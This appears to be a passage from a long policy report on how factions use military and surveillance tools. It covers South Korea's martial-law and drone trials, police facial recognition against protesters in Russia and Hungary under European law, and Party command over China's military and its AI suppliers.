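The two trial courts that have judged Yoon disagree about when the plot began. The court in the drone case dated the discussions of martial law to about September 2024. The court that convicted him of insurrection dated the plotting to 1 December, two days before the declaration, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *법원 “윤, 계엄 3개월 전부터 준비”…내란죄 형량 무거워지나*. If the plotting began only in December, the October drone flights could not have been part of it. Both findings could be right if Yoon's circle spent the autumn preparing for martial law in general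 and decided to use troops against parliament only at the end. An appeals court is due to rule in the insurrection case in January 2027 and may have to choose a date.

This case meets the test for factional use better than the American cases do. There is evidence of who gave the orders and who stood to gain, and the minister excluded the officials most likely to ask about the purpose. The notes are the strongest evidence, but they record the thinking of a man the trial court considered a fairly passive participant.

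### Yoon's defence

Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a legitimate response to the balloons and an act of self-defence. After the trial verdict, they said that treating such an operation as a crime ignored the state's basic duty to defend itself. According to Al Bayan's *كوريا الجنوبية.. السجن 30 عاماً بحق الرئيس السابق على وقع إرسال مسيّرات*, they also deny that Yoon ordered the flights or approved them afterwards, and they call the prosecution's account guesswork.

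Yoon could argue both that he did not order the operation and that it was lawful. Together, though, these claims imply that a minister repeatedly sent military aircraft over an enemy capital without his president's approval, which the courts did not believe. The appeals court treated Yoon's denial as a reason for a harsher sentence.

The balloon argument is stronger. The balloons were real, and dropping leaflets in return was a fairly mild response. When Yoon declared martial law, he spoke of rooting out "pro-North Korean anti-state forces" and accused the opposition of paralysing the government. He did not cite a North Korean attack, so if the drones were meant to supply his justification, he did not use it.

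The prosecution answers that the provocation failed, since North Korea threatened retaliation but did not attack. The trial court added that nobody could have known in advance that North Korea would hold back. According to Segye Ilbo's *윤석열, ‘북한 무인기 작전’ 혐의 2심 징역 23년…7년 감형*, the appeals court found that the balloon threat had not changed in a way that called for a new response after Kim Yong-hyun became minister in September. This finding leaves the defence without a good explanation for the timing of the drone operation.

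### The vote in the National Assembly

Yoon announced martial law on television shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December. Soon afterwards, a military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. But under Article 77 of South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it, and the decree could not lawfully suspend the Assembly's power to do so. The Assembly has 300 seats, so it needed 151 votes.

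Members pushed past police or climbed the fence to reach the chamber. At about 1 a.m., they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with 18 members of Yoon's own party in favor. About three and a half hours later, Yoon announced that he would comply.

No court could have acted as quickly. National Assembly members did not have to establish standing, prove why Yoon had acted, or obtain secret evidence. Under the constitution, they could vote to demand an end to martial law, and the president then had to comply. But the procedure required more than half of them to get into the building, where Yoon had sent soldiers and police.

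### What soldiers and police did that night

Prosecutors counted about 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police officers deployed that night. Several officers later said they had delayed orders or not carried them out. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, testified at the Constitutional Court that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside. Kwak did not do it. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove members of the Assembly.

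Cho Sung-hyun, an officer in the command that defends the capital, testified that his superior had given him a similar order. He said he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge to the Assembly. Another officer in the same command controlled access to the airspace over central Seoul. He held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because he didn't know the purpose of their flight.

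The first helicopters landed shortly before midnight. Soldiers broke windows to enter the main building, where the Assembly's staff had piled up furniture and were spraying fire extinguishers at them. The soldiers had not reached the chamber when the members voted, a little over an hour after the landing. If the helicopters had arrived 40 minutes earlier, soldiers might have got inside before 151 members did.

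The police did more to obstruct the vote. They closed the gates, let members in for about half an hour, then closed the gates again after the decree. Police commanders followed the decree, although officers along the fence did not stop everyone who climbed it.

In its April 2025 judgment, the Constitutional Court answered Yoon's argument that a few hours of martial law had done little harm. It said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively, so Yoon could not take credit for the soldiers' and police officers' restraint.

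The soldiers' reluctance is hard to separate from confusion. Many had been told little about their mission, and some units arrived late because of poor planning. Yoon has said he sent a small force because he wanted only to keep order. But the testimony about the bridge and the helicopters describes deliberate delay by officers who did not understand or did not accept their orders. Each delay gave the members more time.

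### Removing a president and putting him on trial

Yoon remained in office and in command of the military after martial law was lifted. The first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December because most members of his party left the chamber. On 14 December the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes, four more than it needed, which immediately suspended his powers. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. ABC Color's *Tribunal rebaja a 23 años la condena al expresidente surcoreano* (2026) reports that the court's central reason was the lack of any sign of an emergency that could justify the decree. The ruling concerned the declaration and the use of troops and did not cover the drones.

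Criminal investigators had more trouble enforcing their orders. On 3 January 2025 the president's security service stopped them from carrying out an arrest warrant, and they arrested him on their second attempt, on 15 January. He became the first sitting South Korean president to be arrested and indicted, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). He was released in March and returned to custody in July because prosecutors feared he would destroy evidence, according to Meduza's *Бывшего президента Южной Кореи обвинили в «пособничестве врагу» из-за отправки беспилотников* (2025).

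The special prosecutor, Cho Eun-suk, took over in June 2025. The Assembly had passed two earlier bills for an independent investigation, but the acting president vetoed both. The independent investigation began only after voters elected an opposition politician, Lee Jae Myung, as president. Yoon's supporters see the timing as evidence of political revenge, though three of the decisions in the table below came before the election.

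| Venue | Decision | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| National Assembly | Demanded an end to martial law, 190–0 | About two and a half hours |
| National Assembly | Impeached Yoon, 204–85 | 11 days |
| Constitutional Court | Removed him from office, 8–0 | Four months |
| Trial court, insurrection case | Life imprisonment | 14 months |
| Trial court, drone case | 30 years | 18 months |
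| Appeals court, drone case | 23 years | Two years |

Many others have faced trial, and OhmyNews follows the cases of 58 defendants. In one of them, an appeals court sentenced former intelligence chief Cho Tae-yong to two and a half years for falsely stating that Yoon had not ordered the arrest of politicians. The court acquitted him of neglecting his duty and said it was hard to determine whether he should have notified the Assembly, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court increases ex-spy chief's sentence to 2 1/2 years* (2026).

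### The drone case in court

Prosecutors first considered charging Yoon with inducing foreign aggression, which requires collusion with a foreign state, but they found no evidence of collusion. On 10 November 2025 they charged him, the minister and Yeo with abuse of power and aiding the enemy. Aiding the enemy covers harm to South Korea's military interests, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone wanted to help North Korea. They charged Kim Yong-dae mainly over the operation's concealment.

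| Defendant | Trial verdict, 12 June 2026 | Appeal verdict, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | 30 years | 23 years |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | 30 years | 23 years |
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence chief | 15 years | 10 years |
| Kim Yong-dae, drone commander | 3 years, suspended | 2 years and 6 months, suspended |

The appeals court agreed that the flights were meant to prepare the ground for martial law, but it defined aiding the enemy more narrowly, requiring actual harm to military interests rather than just the risk of a clash, as Shin and Lee report in *Court cuts Yoon’s sentence to 23 years in case over alleged plot*. The judges feared that a looser definition would criminalize too much military activity. They still found actual harm, because the operation had wasted military resources and the crash had exposed secrets. They were not convinced that the defendants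 knew a crash would also reveal the drone's route and launch site.

The judges also treated the two offences as a single act, which reduced the sentences. The special prosecutor had called the crime worse than insurrection because it risked war. The narrower definition may reassure commanders who must respond to real provocations, since raising tension would not by itself be a crime.

One of the three appeals judges, Min Seong-cheol, dissented. He agreed that the flights were meant to prepare for martial law, but thought this made them part of the insurrection, for which Yoon was already on trial. He would have dismissed the charges as a second prosecution for the same crime. His objection would not help Yoon much in the insurrection case, because Min considered the flights part of the plot.

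Both courts heard most of the evidence in private because it contained military secrets, and neither judgment was public when the appeals court ruled. The public has therefore had to rely on summaries and news reports, although the judges could examine the classified evidence. The minister's lawyer asked the appeals court to publish its judgment, and the presiding judge said he would consider it. Yoon and the minister intend to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to 조.

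### The end of the Drone Operations Command

In September 2025, a panel of civilian, military and government experts began examining the units linked to martial law. In January 2026 it recommended disbanding the Drone Operations Command. The panel said the command duplicated the work of the services and did not cite the command's role in the Pyongyang flights, according to The Korea Herald's *Army’s new drone unit raises efficiency concerns*. The command had faced criticism for this duplication since its launch. But the panel was set up to prevent another attempt at martial law, so critics had some reason to see the recommendation as retribution. KBS World's *Vers une dissolution du Commandement des opérations de drones* reports critics' fear that disbanding the command would weaken South Korea's drone forces.

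The government went ahead and replaced the command on 1 November 2026 with the Defense Drone Agency, which has 100 staff, down from about 280. The agency plans, tests and helps to buy drones but commands no combat units, according to The Korea Times' *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* (2026). The army, air force and marines took over the command's aircraft and will each fly their own reconnaissance and strike missions. The Joint Chiefs oversee how these missions fit into wider operations.

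The change removes the route the minister used. He could give an order to one commander, who had drones and crews and whose only task was to operate them. A future minister would have to go through a service with its own senior officers. But more commanders will now have strike drones, and the military plans to buy more than 20,000 cheap expendable ones. A minister who finds one cooperative officer may therefore have more drones to use. The Joint Chiefs' role helps only if a minister cannot overrule them as easily as Kim Yong-hyun did.

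### Uncrewed aircraft under a short chain of command

The case is about who controls uncrewed aircraft. No published evidence shows that AI made any decision in the Pyongyang operation. People chose the target and the dates, and soldiers launched the drones. The appeals court's discussion of a stored flight path suggests that a drone could follow a set route, which an ordinary autopilot can do.

Using drones made the operation easier to order. A pilot flying to Pyongyang would have risked death or capture and would probably have wanted a convincing reason to go. North Korea could also have questioned a captured pilot. With drones, the minister risked only equipment, and his government could decline to confirm that the aircraft were South Korean.

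He still needed people to carry out the flights, and some of them slowed him down. The trial court found that officers at the Joint Chiefs suspected his intentions and responded passively. It said the flights would otherwise have been more frequent and might have led to an armed clash. These staff officers acted in October similarly to the soldiers at the Assembly in December, although the officers only reduced the number of flights.

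The difference may be in what each group could see. Soldiers at the Assembly faced elected politicians and a crowd while the country watched on television. The people launching drones had an order that looked like a normal military response to the balloons, so they had little reason to suspect that it served a faction or to refuse it. Even Kim Yong-dae, who commanded them, apparently did not know its real purpose, which is one reason the courts suspended his sentence.

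This also limits another of the reform panel's proposals. The panel wanted the law to state clearly that soldiers may refuse illegal orders and to give criteria for recognising them, according to Dong-Ilbo's *South Korea to disband Drone Operations Command* (2026). Such a law would have supported Kwak and Cho Sung-hyun, but it would have done little for a launch crew that was told the flights were a response to North Korean balloons. Some researchers worry that AI could eventually replace soldiers who hesitate, but in October 2024 withholding the purpose of the flights was enough to get the drones launched. A rule requiring the Joint Chiefs' written agreement to any cross-border flight would have been more useful, because the Joint Chiefs knew the balloon threat had not changed and already doubted the minister's reasons.

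## Facial recognition against demonstrators in Russia and Hungary

The size of the crowd outside South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024 gave demonstrators some protection, because police could not easily identify them later. Facial recognition weakens that protection. The software reduces a photograph of a face to a set of measurements and searches a database for the closest match. Police can use it live, to check everyone who passes a camera against a list of wanted faces, or afterwards, to check a picture from a demonstration against identity photographs. The second method needs only an officer, a picture and access to the database, so a government can punish demonstrators with far fewer people than Yoon needed.

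### A cardboard figure in the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Russian police charged the activist Konstantin Kotov with repeatedly breaking the rules on public events, an offence punishable by up to five years in prison. On 23 August Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov holding a banner about the charge. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) describes how the police responded.

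A police anti-extremism unit monitoring the internet found pictures of the protest on a public Telegram channel. Glukhin's name did not appear in them. By 26 August the unit knew who he was and where he lived, which it attributed in its report only to "operational-search activities". Officers arrested him at a metro station on 30 August. He says they told him the metro's cameras had recognised him.

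Russian law lets a person protest alone without notifying the authorities, unless the protest involves a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about €283. The appeal court considered it irrelevant that he had protested peacefully. In January 2020 he applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

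### Proving a search that left no record

Glukhin could not show directly that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record such searches or tell the people they traced. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, had found that police files on demonstrators typically recorded that an officer had "identified" someone, but not how. The Strasbourg judges asked the Russian government about this, but it did not answer.

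The judges therefore inferred that the police had used facial recognition, because they had identified a stranger from photographs in under two days and offered no other explanation. The government had also defended its actions by citing a decree that requires some metro stations to have cameras able to identify "target persons", and the judges read this as an implicit admission.

The inference that police used facial recognition is stronger for the identification than for the arrest. The government told the court that Glukhin was not on any wanted list, and a live system can only flag faces that someone has entered into it. The police might instead have waited at a station he often used. But the outcome did not depend on the live cameras, since the judges held that identifying him from the Telegram pictures was already unjustified. Their willingness to draw an inference matters beyond this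 case, because a police force could otherwise defeat such complaints by keeping no records.

### What the judges decided

The court ruled unanimously for Glukhin on 4 July 2023. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, call the ruling the court's first judgment on whether the technology is compatible with human rights.

On freedom of expression (Article 10), the judges found that Glukhin had not blocked or endangered anyone or damaged anything. His only offence was failing to give notice, and the Russian courts had offered no good reason for punishing a peaceful protest on that ground alone.

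On private life (Article 8), the judges accepted that Russian law gave the police some basis for collecting the images. They had "strong doubts" that the law was good enough, because it allowed the processing of biometric data (measurements of the body that identify a person) in connection with any court proceedings, however trivial, and the government could not point to any authorisation procedure or supervision. Rather than decide the case on those doubts, they assumed that the police were pursuing the legitimate aim of preventing crime and asked whether the measures were "necessary in a democratic society".

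The judges weighed the intrusion against the offence. They considered facial recognition highly intrusive and said its live use requires the strongest justification. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which the Convention gives special protection, while his offence was only a minor administrative one. The judges added that using the technology to arrest peaceful protesters could deter other people from protesting. They awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

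The court did not rule out all police use of facial recognition. It accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification, and it left open how serious an offence at a demonstration would have to be to justify using the technology. A government would have a much better case if it wanted to trace someone who had thrown a petrol bomb.

### A judgment that Russia does not recognise

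Russia was no longer a member of the Council of Europe when Glukhin won his case. The Council is the human rights organisation to which the court belongs, and is separate from the European Union. It expelled Russia on 16 March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention six months later. The court could still hear the case because the events dated from 2019, and a departing state remains responsible for what it did as a member. The Russian government had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022.

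Russian law also forbids enforcement of the Glukhin judgment, which became final on 4 October 2023. *How to ensure the implementation of judgments of the European Court*, Vaughan's September 2026 report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, explains that a law in force since June 2022 bars enforcement of any Strasbourg judgment that became final after 15 March 2022.

The Committee of Ministers, in which member governments supervise compliance, has not closed the case. The Council of Europe's *Table of cases and groups of cases concerning the Russian Federation* (2025) lists it under enhanced supervision, with no meeting held on it and no information received from Russia. In a later letter to Russia's foreign minister, the Council of Europe said there was no sign that Russia had taken any measure to carry out the court's judgments since 2022.

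Vaughan puts Russia's total debt under these judgments at more than €3.3 billion, including interest. His committee wants member states to let claimants enforce their awards in courts outside Russia, which might eventually allow Glukhin to collect his €16,200. It also proposes sanctions on individual officials, but only for killings, torture and slavery, so they would not cover the officers who traced Glukhin. Foreign courts could not make Moscow delete his data or change how it uses its cameras.

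Live facial recognition spread to more of those cameras while the case was pending. A little over 3,000 had it in September 2017, and all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had it by September 2020. By 2022 the city had more than 220,000 cameras. OVD-Info's *Stalker state*, from August 2023, counted at least 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters, including 141 in which police detained people preventively. Most of these cases probably predate the judgment, so the figures cannot show whether it had any effect. But the authorities had by then extended the system to men avoiding the military draft, and Kyrgyzstan, where many of those men had fled, had joined it. Independent Russian media later reported that police used cameras to trace people who had attended the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's funeral in March 2024.

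### Hungary's law of March 2025

On 18 March 2025, a day after receiving the bill, Hungary's parliament amended its laws on assemblies, on infractions (offences too minor for the criminal courts) and on the state's register of facial images. The amended assembly law banned assemblies that break a 2021 law against showing homosexuality or gender change to children. Attending a banned assembly became an infraction, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and organising one became a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

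The third change allowed police to use facial recognition for all infractions, including jaywalking, according to *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. Police could previously use it only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence.

Hungary already had a state-run system called Dragonfly that collects biometric data and lets police identify people from their faces, according to Context, a news outlet of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Context also reports that Budapest has over 10,000 cameras made by the Chinese company Huawei, although this does not show that police can search the footage from all of them.

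Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government said that the law protected children. It is difficult to keep children away from a march through a city centre, and the government could point to the large majorities voters had given it. But protecting children is a stronger reason to regulate the route or content of a march than to identify the adults who attended, since identifying them a week later does not change what any child saw.

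### The march of 28 June

The police banned the Budapest Pride march planned for 28 June 2025. The city's opposition mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event that did not need police approval. Three days before the march, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) described the police as caught in an open conflict between the national and city governments and warned that officers might use live facial recognition to enforce the ban. New cameras had appeared on lamp posts along the route.

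Well over 100,000 people came, far more than in earlier years, and the police did not break up the march. In July they announced that they would not fine participants, citing confusion about whether the event was lawful. Nothing published shows that police ran facial recognition on the crowd, but they could have done so without acting on the results. As in Glukhin's case, a marcher would have had trouble finding out whether it had been used on them.

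The organisers fared worse. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Karácsony and asked a court to fine him without a trial. Police also investigated the organiser of a march in the city of Pécs in October 2025. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), in a submission with two other Hungarian groups, argued that the government was using such investigations to deter people from taking part in public life. The authorities did not need facial recognition in any of these cases. Karácsony, for example, had announced his role himself.

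### Whether the EU's ban applied

The EU's AI Act restricts how police may identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. The rules depend mainly on how quickly the identification happens.

| | Live identification | Identification afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | The act bans it for law enforcement in public places | The act treats it as high-risk but allows it |
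| Permitted purposes | Finding missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes | Police must have a link to a crime, a threat of one, or a missing person |
| Approval | A judge or independent authority must approve it, with 24 hours' grace to apply in an emergency | A judge or administrative authority must usually approve it within 48 hours |
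| Position on 28 June 2025 | The ban applied, but penalties for breaking it started only in August | These duties did not yet apply |

Attending a banned march is not on the list of serious crimes, so the Hungarian police would have broken the act if they had used live identification against marchers. A European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Hungarian law's legality depended on whether the police used the software live or after the event. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the act, thought that the law clearly fell under the ban, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

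EDRi's *Legal analysis* supports Benifei's position. The Hungarian law let police compare recorded images with a state register, which a government lawyer could describe as identification after the event and so outside the ban. But the AI Act's definition of live identification includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee warned that police might identify demonstrators almost in real time as well as later. A search would probably break the ban if it produced a name while the person was still marching, but probably not if police ran it the following week.

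This leaves a gap that other law only partly fills, because a demonstrator who receives a fine by post may be as frightened of the next march as one whom police stop in the street. A Commission spokesperson told Context that identifying Pride marchers by their faces, whether live or later, would breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A separate directive that governs much police work allows biometric processing only where strictly necessary, so the Hungarian police would have had difficulty justifying facial recognition under either. A second *Legal analysis* by critics of the law adds an argument based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects assembly and expression regardless of how quickly the software identifies people.

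The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments did not want the EU regulating their armed forces and intelligence services. So the act would not have covered the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic even if it had happened in Europe.

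The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if an intelligence agency lends its face-matching software to the police for a march, the act applies to that use. Fining people for an infraction is ordinary law enforcement, and EU judges have held in surveillance cases that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. The exclusion is more dangerous when only the agency uses the system, because outsiders may never learn what it was used for.

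### Who could enforce the ban

National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Act. A Hungarian marcher would therefore have had to complain to a Hungarian regulator about the Hungarian police, and in June 2025 no regulator could yet impose the act's penalties.

A marcher who received a fine could also have contested it in a Hungarian court. EU law takes precedence over national law, so the judge could have asked the EU's Court of Justice what "live" meant, if unsure, and set the fine aside. This would probably have been the quickest way to get a binding answer, but the police decided to fine nobody, which removed the easiest test case.

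The Commission can sue a member state directly. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* quotes a letter urging the Commission to take "immediate, decisive steps" against the law. The Commission had said it would examine the matter but had brought no case by the day of the march.

An earlier case shows how long this takes. The Commission began proceedings over Hungary's 2021 child-protection law within weeks of its adoption and took Hungary to the Court of Justice in December 2022. In June 2025 an advocate general, who advises the court's judges, concluded that the law broke EU law. The judges had still not ruled when the marchers set off later that month, four years after parliament passed the law.

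Orbán's government, which had written Hungary's facial recognition law, lost the parliamentary election of April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party before any court had acted on the law. The law remains in force until parliament repeals it or a court stops its use. It is unclear how far the new majority has gone in undoing it. Repealing the ban on assemblies would remove the reason for identifying marchers, but unless parliament also narrowed the rules on facial recognition, police could still use it to search for people who commit other infractions.

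### Public order or political advantage

The Russian case meets much of the test for factional use. A police unit for combating extremism pursued Glukhin for supporting a prosecuted critic of the authorities, under rules too loose to stop it, and the people in power benefited from the deterrent effect. Russia answered that it was enforcing a notification rule that applied to everyone. OVD-Info replied that police do not use facial recognition on a mass scale against jaywalkers and fare dodgers, and concluded that the main aim was to persecute opponents. OVD-Info is a critic of the government, but its comparison is fair because Glukhin's offence was just as minor.

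The evidence does not show who ordered Glukhin's arrest, or suggest that anyone above the metro police asked for it. Article 18 of the Convention prohibits hidden political motives, and the court found that Russia had broken it in Navalny's case but made no such finding in Glukhin's. But a unit that regularly looks for unauthorised protests does not need a separate order for each one, so a missing order matters less here than it did with the South Korean drones.

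Hungary is almost the reverse, because the political direction was public. In February 2025, before the bill existed, Orbán told the organisers of Pride not to bother preparing that year's parade. Parliament then supplied the legal authority. A year before an election, the law forced opposition politicians to choose between defending an unpopular cause and staying silent. That effect supports a charge of partisan motive, but governments often pass laws that embarrass their opponents, and the marchers were more a minority the government disapproved of than rivals for power.

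There is no evidence in the Hungarian case that AI was used. The threat to identify marchers could have kept people at home without a single facial recognition search, but the turnout suggests that it failed or even backfired. The case shows a government acquiring a tool that a faction could use, but does not establish that a faction used it.

### An ignored ruling and a slow one

Glukhin waited almost three and a half years for a judgment that his government had already refused to obey. The European Court of Human Rights still rules against Russia. It delivered 156 judgments on Russia in 2025, 153 of which found at least one violation, and 6,642 applications were pending in July 2026 (European Court of Human Rights, 2026).

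Hungary remains inside both European court systems and still generally responds to them. In March 2026 the Council of Europe's *Information relating to payment awaited or information received incomplete* (2026) listed 12 Hungarian cases in which it lacked full information about payment, and 1,792 Russian ones. The ratio exaggerates the difference in behaviour, because Russia lost far more cases and the list includes missing paperwork as well as unpaid awards.

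Hungary has not always obeyed the Court of Justice, which in June 2024 ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum. Orbán's government refused to pay, and the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. The Council of Europe has no comparable payments to withhold from Russia, so Vaughan's committee is looking to Russian assets abroad.

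A ruling that comes four years late cannot undo the harm to people who stayed away from a march out of fear, and interim orders help only if someone requests them in time. But a late binding ruling can still stop the next ban, and it also applies to later governments.

The Glukhin judgment is also more useful in Hungary than in Russia, because Hungary is a party to the Convention. A Hungarian whom police trace from a photograph of a peaceful march could rely on the same reasoning. That person could also cite an older judgment against Russia, final since 2011, in which the court condemned Moscow's repeated bans on marches by gay and transgender people. Russia last sent the Committee of Ministers information about that case in October 2018, when it was still a member.

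## China: Party command instead of an outside venue

Glukhin could take his case to a court, although Russia ignored the judgment in his favour. China has no comparable venue for a dispute over who commands a military system. The Communist Party commands the People's Liberation Army, and a dispute inside it goes up the Party's hierarchy until someone settles it. Xi Jinping is at the top, leading both the Party and the military.

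### How the Party commands the military

Under the principle of "absolute leadership", the armed forces answer to the Party and not to government ministries. They take orders from the Central Military Commission, which is formally two bodies, one belonging to the Party and one to the state, but in practice both have the same members. The defence minister mostly handles diplomacy and commands no troops.

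Xi chairs the Commission. Saunders writes in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* that Xi claims the right to make every military decision under its "chairman responsibility system". For years he used that right sparingly. Many scholars describe a tacit bargain in which the Party left military matters largely to the generals in return for their loyalty.

Two groups of officers monitor the rest of the PLA. Political commissars share authority with unit commanders and are responsible for loyalty, morale and personnel. They are usually career political officers and do not need to know the equipment well. In 2012, for example, the Commission gave the air force's top commissar post to Tian Xiusi, who had served in the army since 1968 (Allen, Chao and Kinsella, 2013, *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*). Discipline inspectors investigate corruption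 and disobedience. Both groups belong to the force they monitor, so the PLA essentially polices itself.

### Why no court can decide who commands a system

China's military courts sit inside the PLA and mainly try service members accused of crimes. Civilian courts hear some cases that involve the military. An official report translated by Supreme People's Court Monitor (2024) records 10,418 concluded cases of this kind and mentions the rights of military personnel and the closure of businesses the military used to run.

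Suppose the command responsible for operations around Taiwan wants intercepted signals for an AI model that finds ships, and the force that holds the signals refuses. A military court could not decide which of them is entitled to the data, though it could try an officer who took a bribe over the software contract. The Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from accepting lawsuits over acts of state in national defence. A judge also could not strike down the arrangement as unconstitutional, because the legislature's standing committee interprets the constitution.

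In 2014 Party leaders promised to govern the military according to law, but *Ruling the PLA According to Law* explains that they made the Party's absolute leadership a core requirement of that law. A court that overruled the Central Military Commission on a question of command would therefore violate the principle that military law is supposed to protect.

The two commands would have to take their dispute to the Commission's staff and, if that failed, to the Commission itself. The Pentagon also settles such refusals internally, but under a published procedure with a seven-day deadline.

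### The networks that AI depends on

On 19 April 2024 Xi abolished the Strategic Support Force, which had combined the military's space, cyber and electronic warfare units since the end of 2015. Its successors are the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force, which runs the networks connecting the rest of the military. All three report directly to the Commission.

An AI model for finding ships would probably need satellite pictures, intercepted signals and a network to carry them. Before the change, one headquarters below the Commission managed much of this. The Commission now has direct authority over each part, which gives Xi, its chairman, more direct control over the data. The Commission also has to settle any disagreement among the three forces, and since January 2026 it has had only one active member besides Xi.

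The government never explained in detail why it broke up the force. It may have wanted closer control, or it may have been disappointed with how the force worked. No public evidence suggests that a dispute over an AI system caused the change.

### Whether a model can be politically reliable

Chinese military writers expect AI to transform warfare into what they call "intelligentised" war, but many doubt that current systems are ready. They worry that the PLA has little recent combat data, that nobody can follow how a model reaches its answer, and that an enemy could feed the model false information. Articles in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, have argued that AI should assist commanders rather than replace them.

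Western officers share most of these worries, but the Party has another reason to keep people in charge. A commissar can question an officer, read his file and block his promotion, but these methods don't work on a model. China requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", but those rules cover only services offered to the public, and giving approved answers about politics doesn't ensure that a model will identify a ship correctly.

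AI also appeals to a leader who distrusts his generals. The PLA has complained for about a decade that some of its commanders cannot judge a situation or make decisions, and a good model could make such commanders less important. The Commission would then depend more on the engineers who train and maintain the model, and it would need a way to check their loyalty and competence too.

### What a supplier may refuse

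A Chinese company can decline to bid for military work. If it accepts a contract, the National Defence Law requires it to deliver what the military specified. The National Intelligence Law requires all organisations to cooperate with intelligence work. During a defence mobilisation, the state can requisition civilian property in return for compensation. A company can complain about how the military ran a tender, but the complaint goes to the military's own procurement officials.

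Chinese companies do sometimes restrict military use in their licences. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that prohibited military use "in any way", then released its next major model, R1, under a licence without that ban. Reuters later found PLA procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The military would hardly have needed the company's consent, because anyone can download and run the models. Reuters also reported in 2024 that researchers at PLA institutes had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for military purposes. Meta said that its terms forbade this, but it could not switch off their copy.

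No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have refused the PLA as openly as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Some may still be reluctant, and they could bid too high or work slowly without outsiders noticing. Companies that sell abroad also have a reason to keep quiet about military work, since the Pentagon lists businesses it links to the PLA, as it did with Hesai.

### The removals of 2023 to 2026

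| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Xi removed the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear missiles, after investigations of equipment problems |
| November 2024 | The purge reached Miao Hua, who ran the Commission's political work |
| 2025 | It spread to other leaders of the political work system and to General He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Commission |
| 24 January 2026 | The defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff |
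| May 2026 | Two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, received suspended death sentences |
| Late August 2026 | Zhang and Liu lost their seats on the state Commission |
| 21 September 2026 | The Politburo expelled both men from the Party and sent their cases towards military prosecutors |
| 29 October 2026 | The Party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 of its members and alternates |

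The Lowy Institute describes the first two waves, and the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026) reports the sentences. Sixteen of the 33 people expelled in October were senior military officials, according to Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến chưa từng thấy* (2026).

Of the Commission's seven members in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remain. Zhang, who is not related to the fallen general, made his career as a commissar and led the military's discipline inspectors from 2017. In October the Central Committee promoted him to the Politburo, but ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports that the committee did not announce anyone to fill the Commission's empty seats.

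The number of officers purged below the Commission is less certain. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of 101 generals and lieutenant generals, including their naval equivalents, who were purged or potentially purged between 2022 and February 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, the government had officially purged 36 of them. The other 65 are potential cases, and some of those officers may return.

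### Rival explanations, and the absence of AI

The official explanation has two parts. In January a *PLA Daily* editorial accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of "seriously trampling on and undermining" the chairman responsibility system, in China Daily's English wording (2026). In September the Politburo said they had formed self-serving cliques and taken huge bribes for helping others win promotion, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). ISDP's *When Loyalty Becomes Liability* interprets the January charges as mainly political, because they concern obedience more than money.

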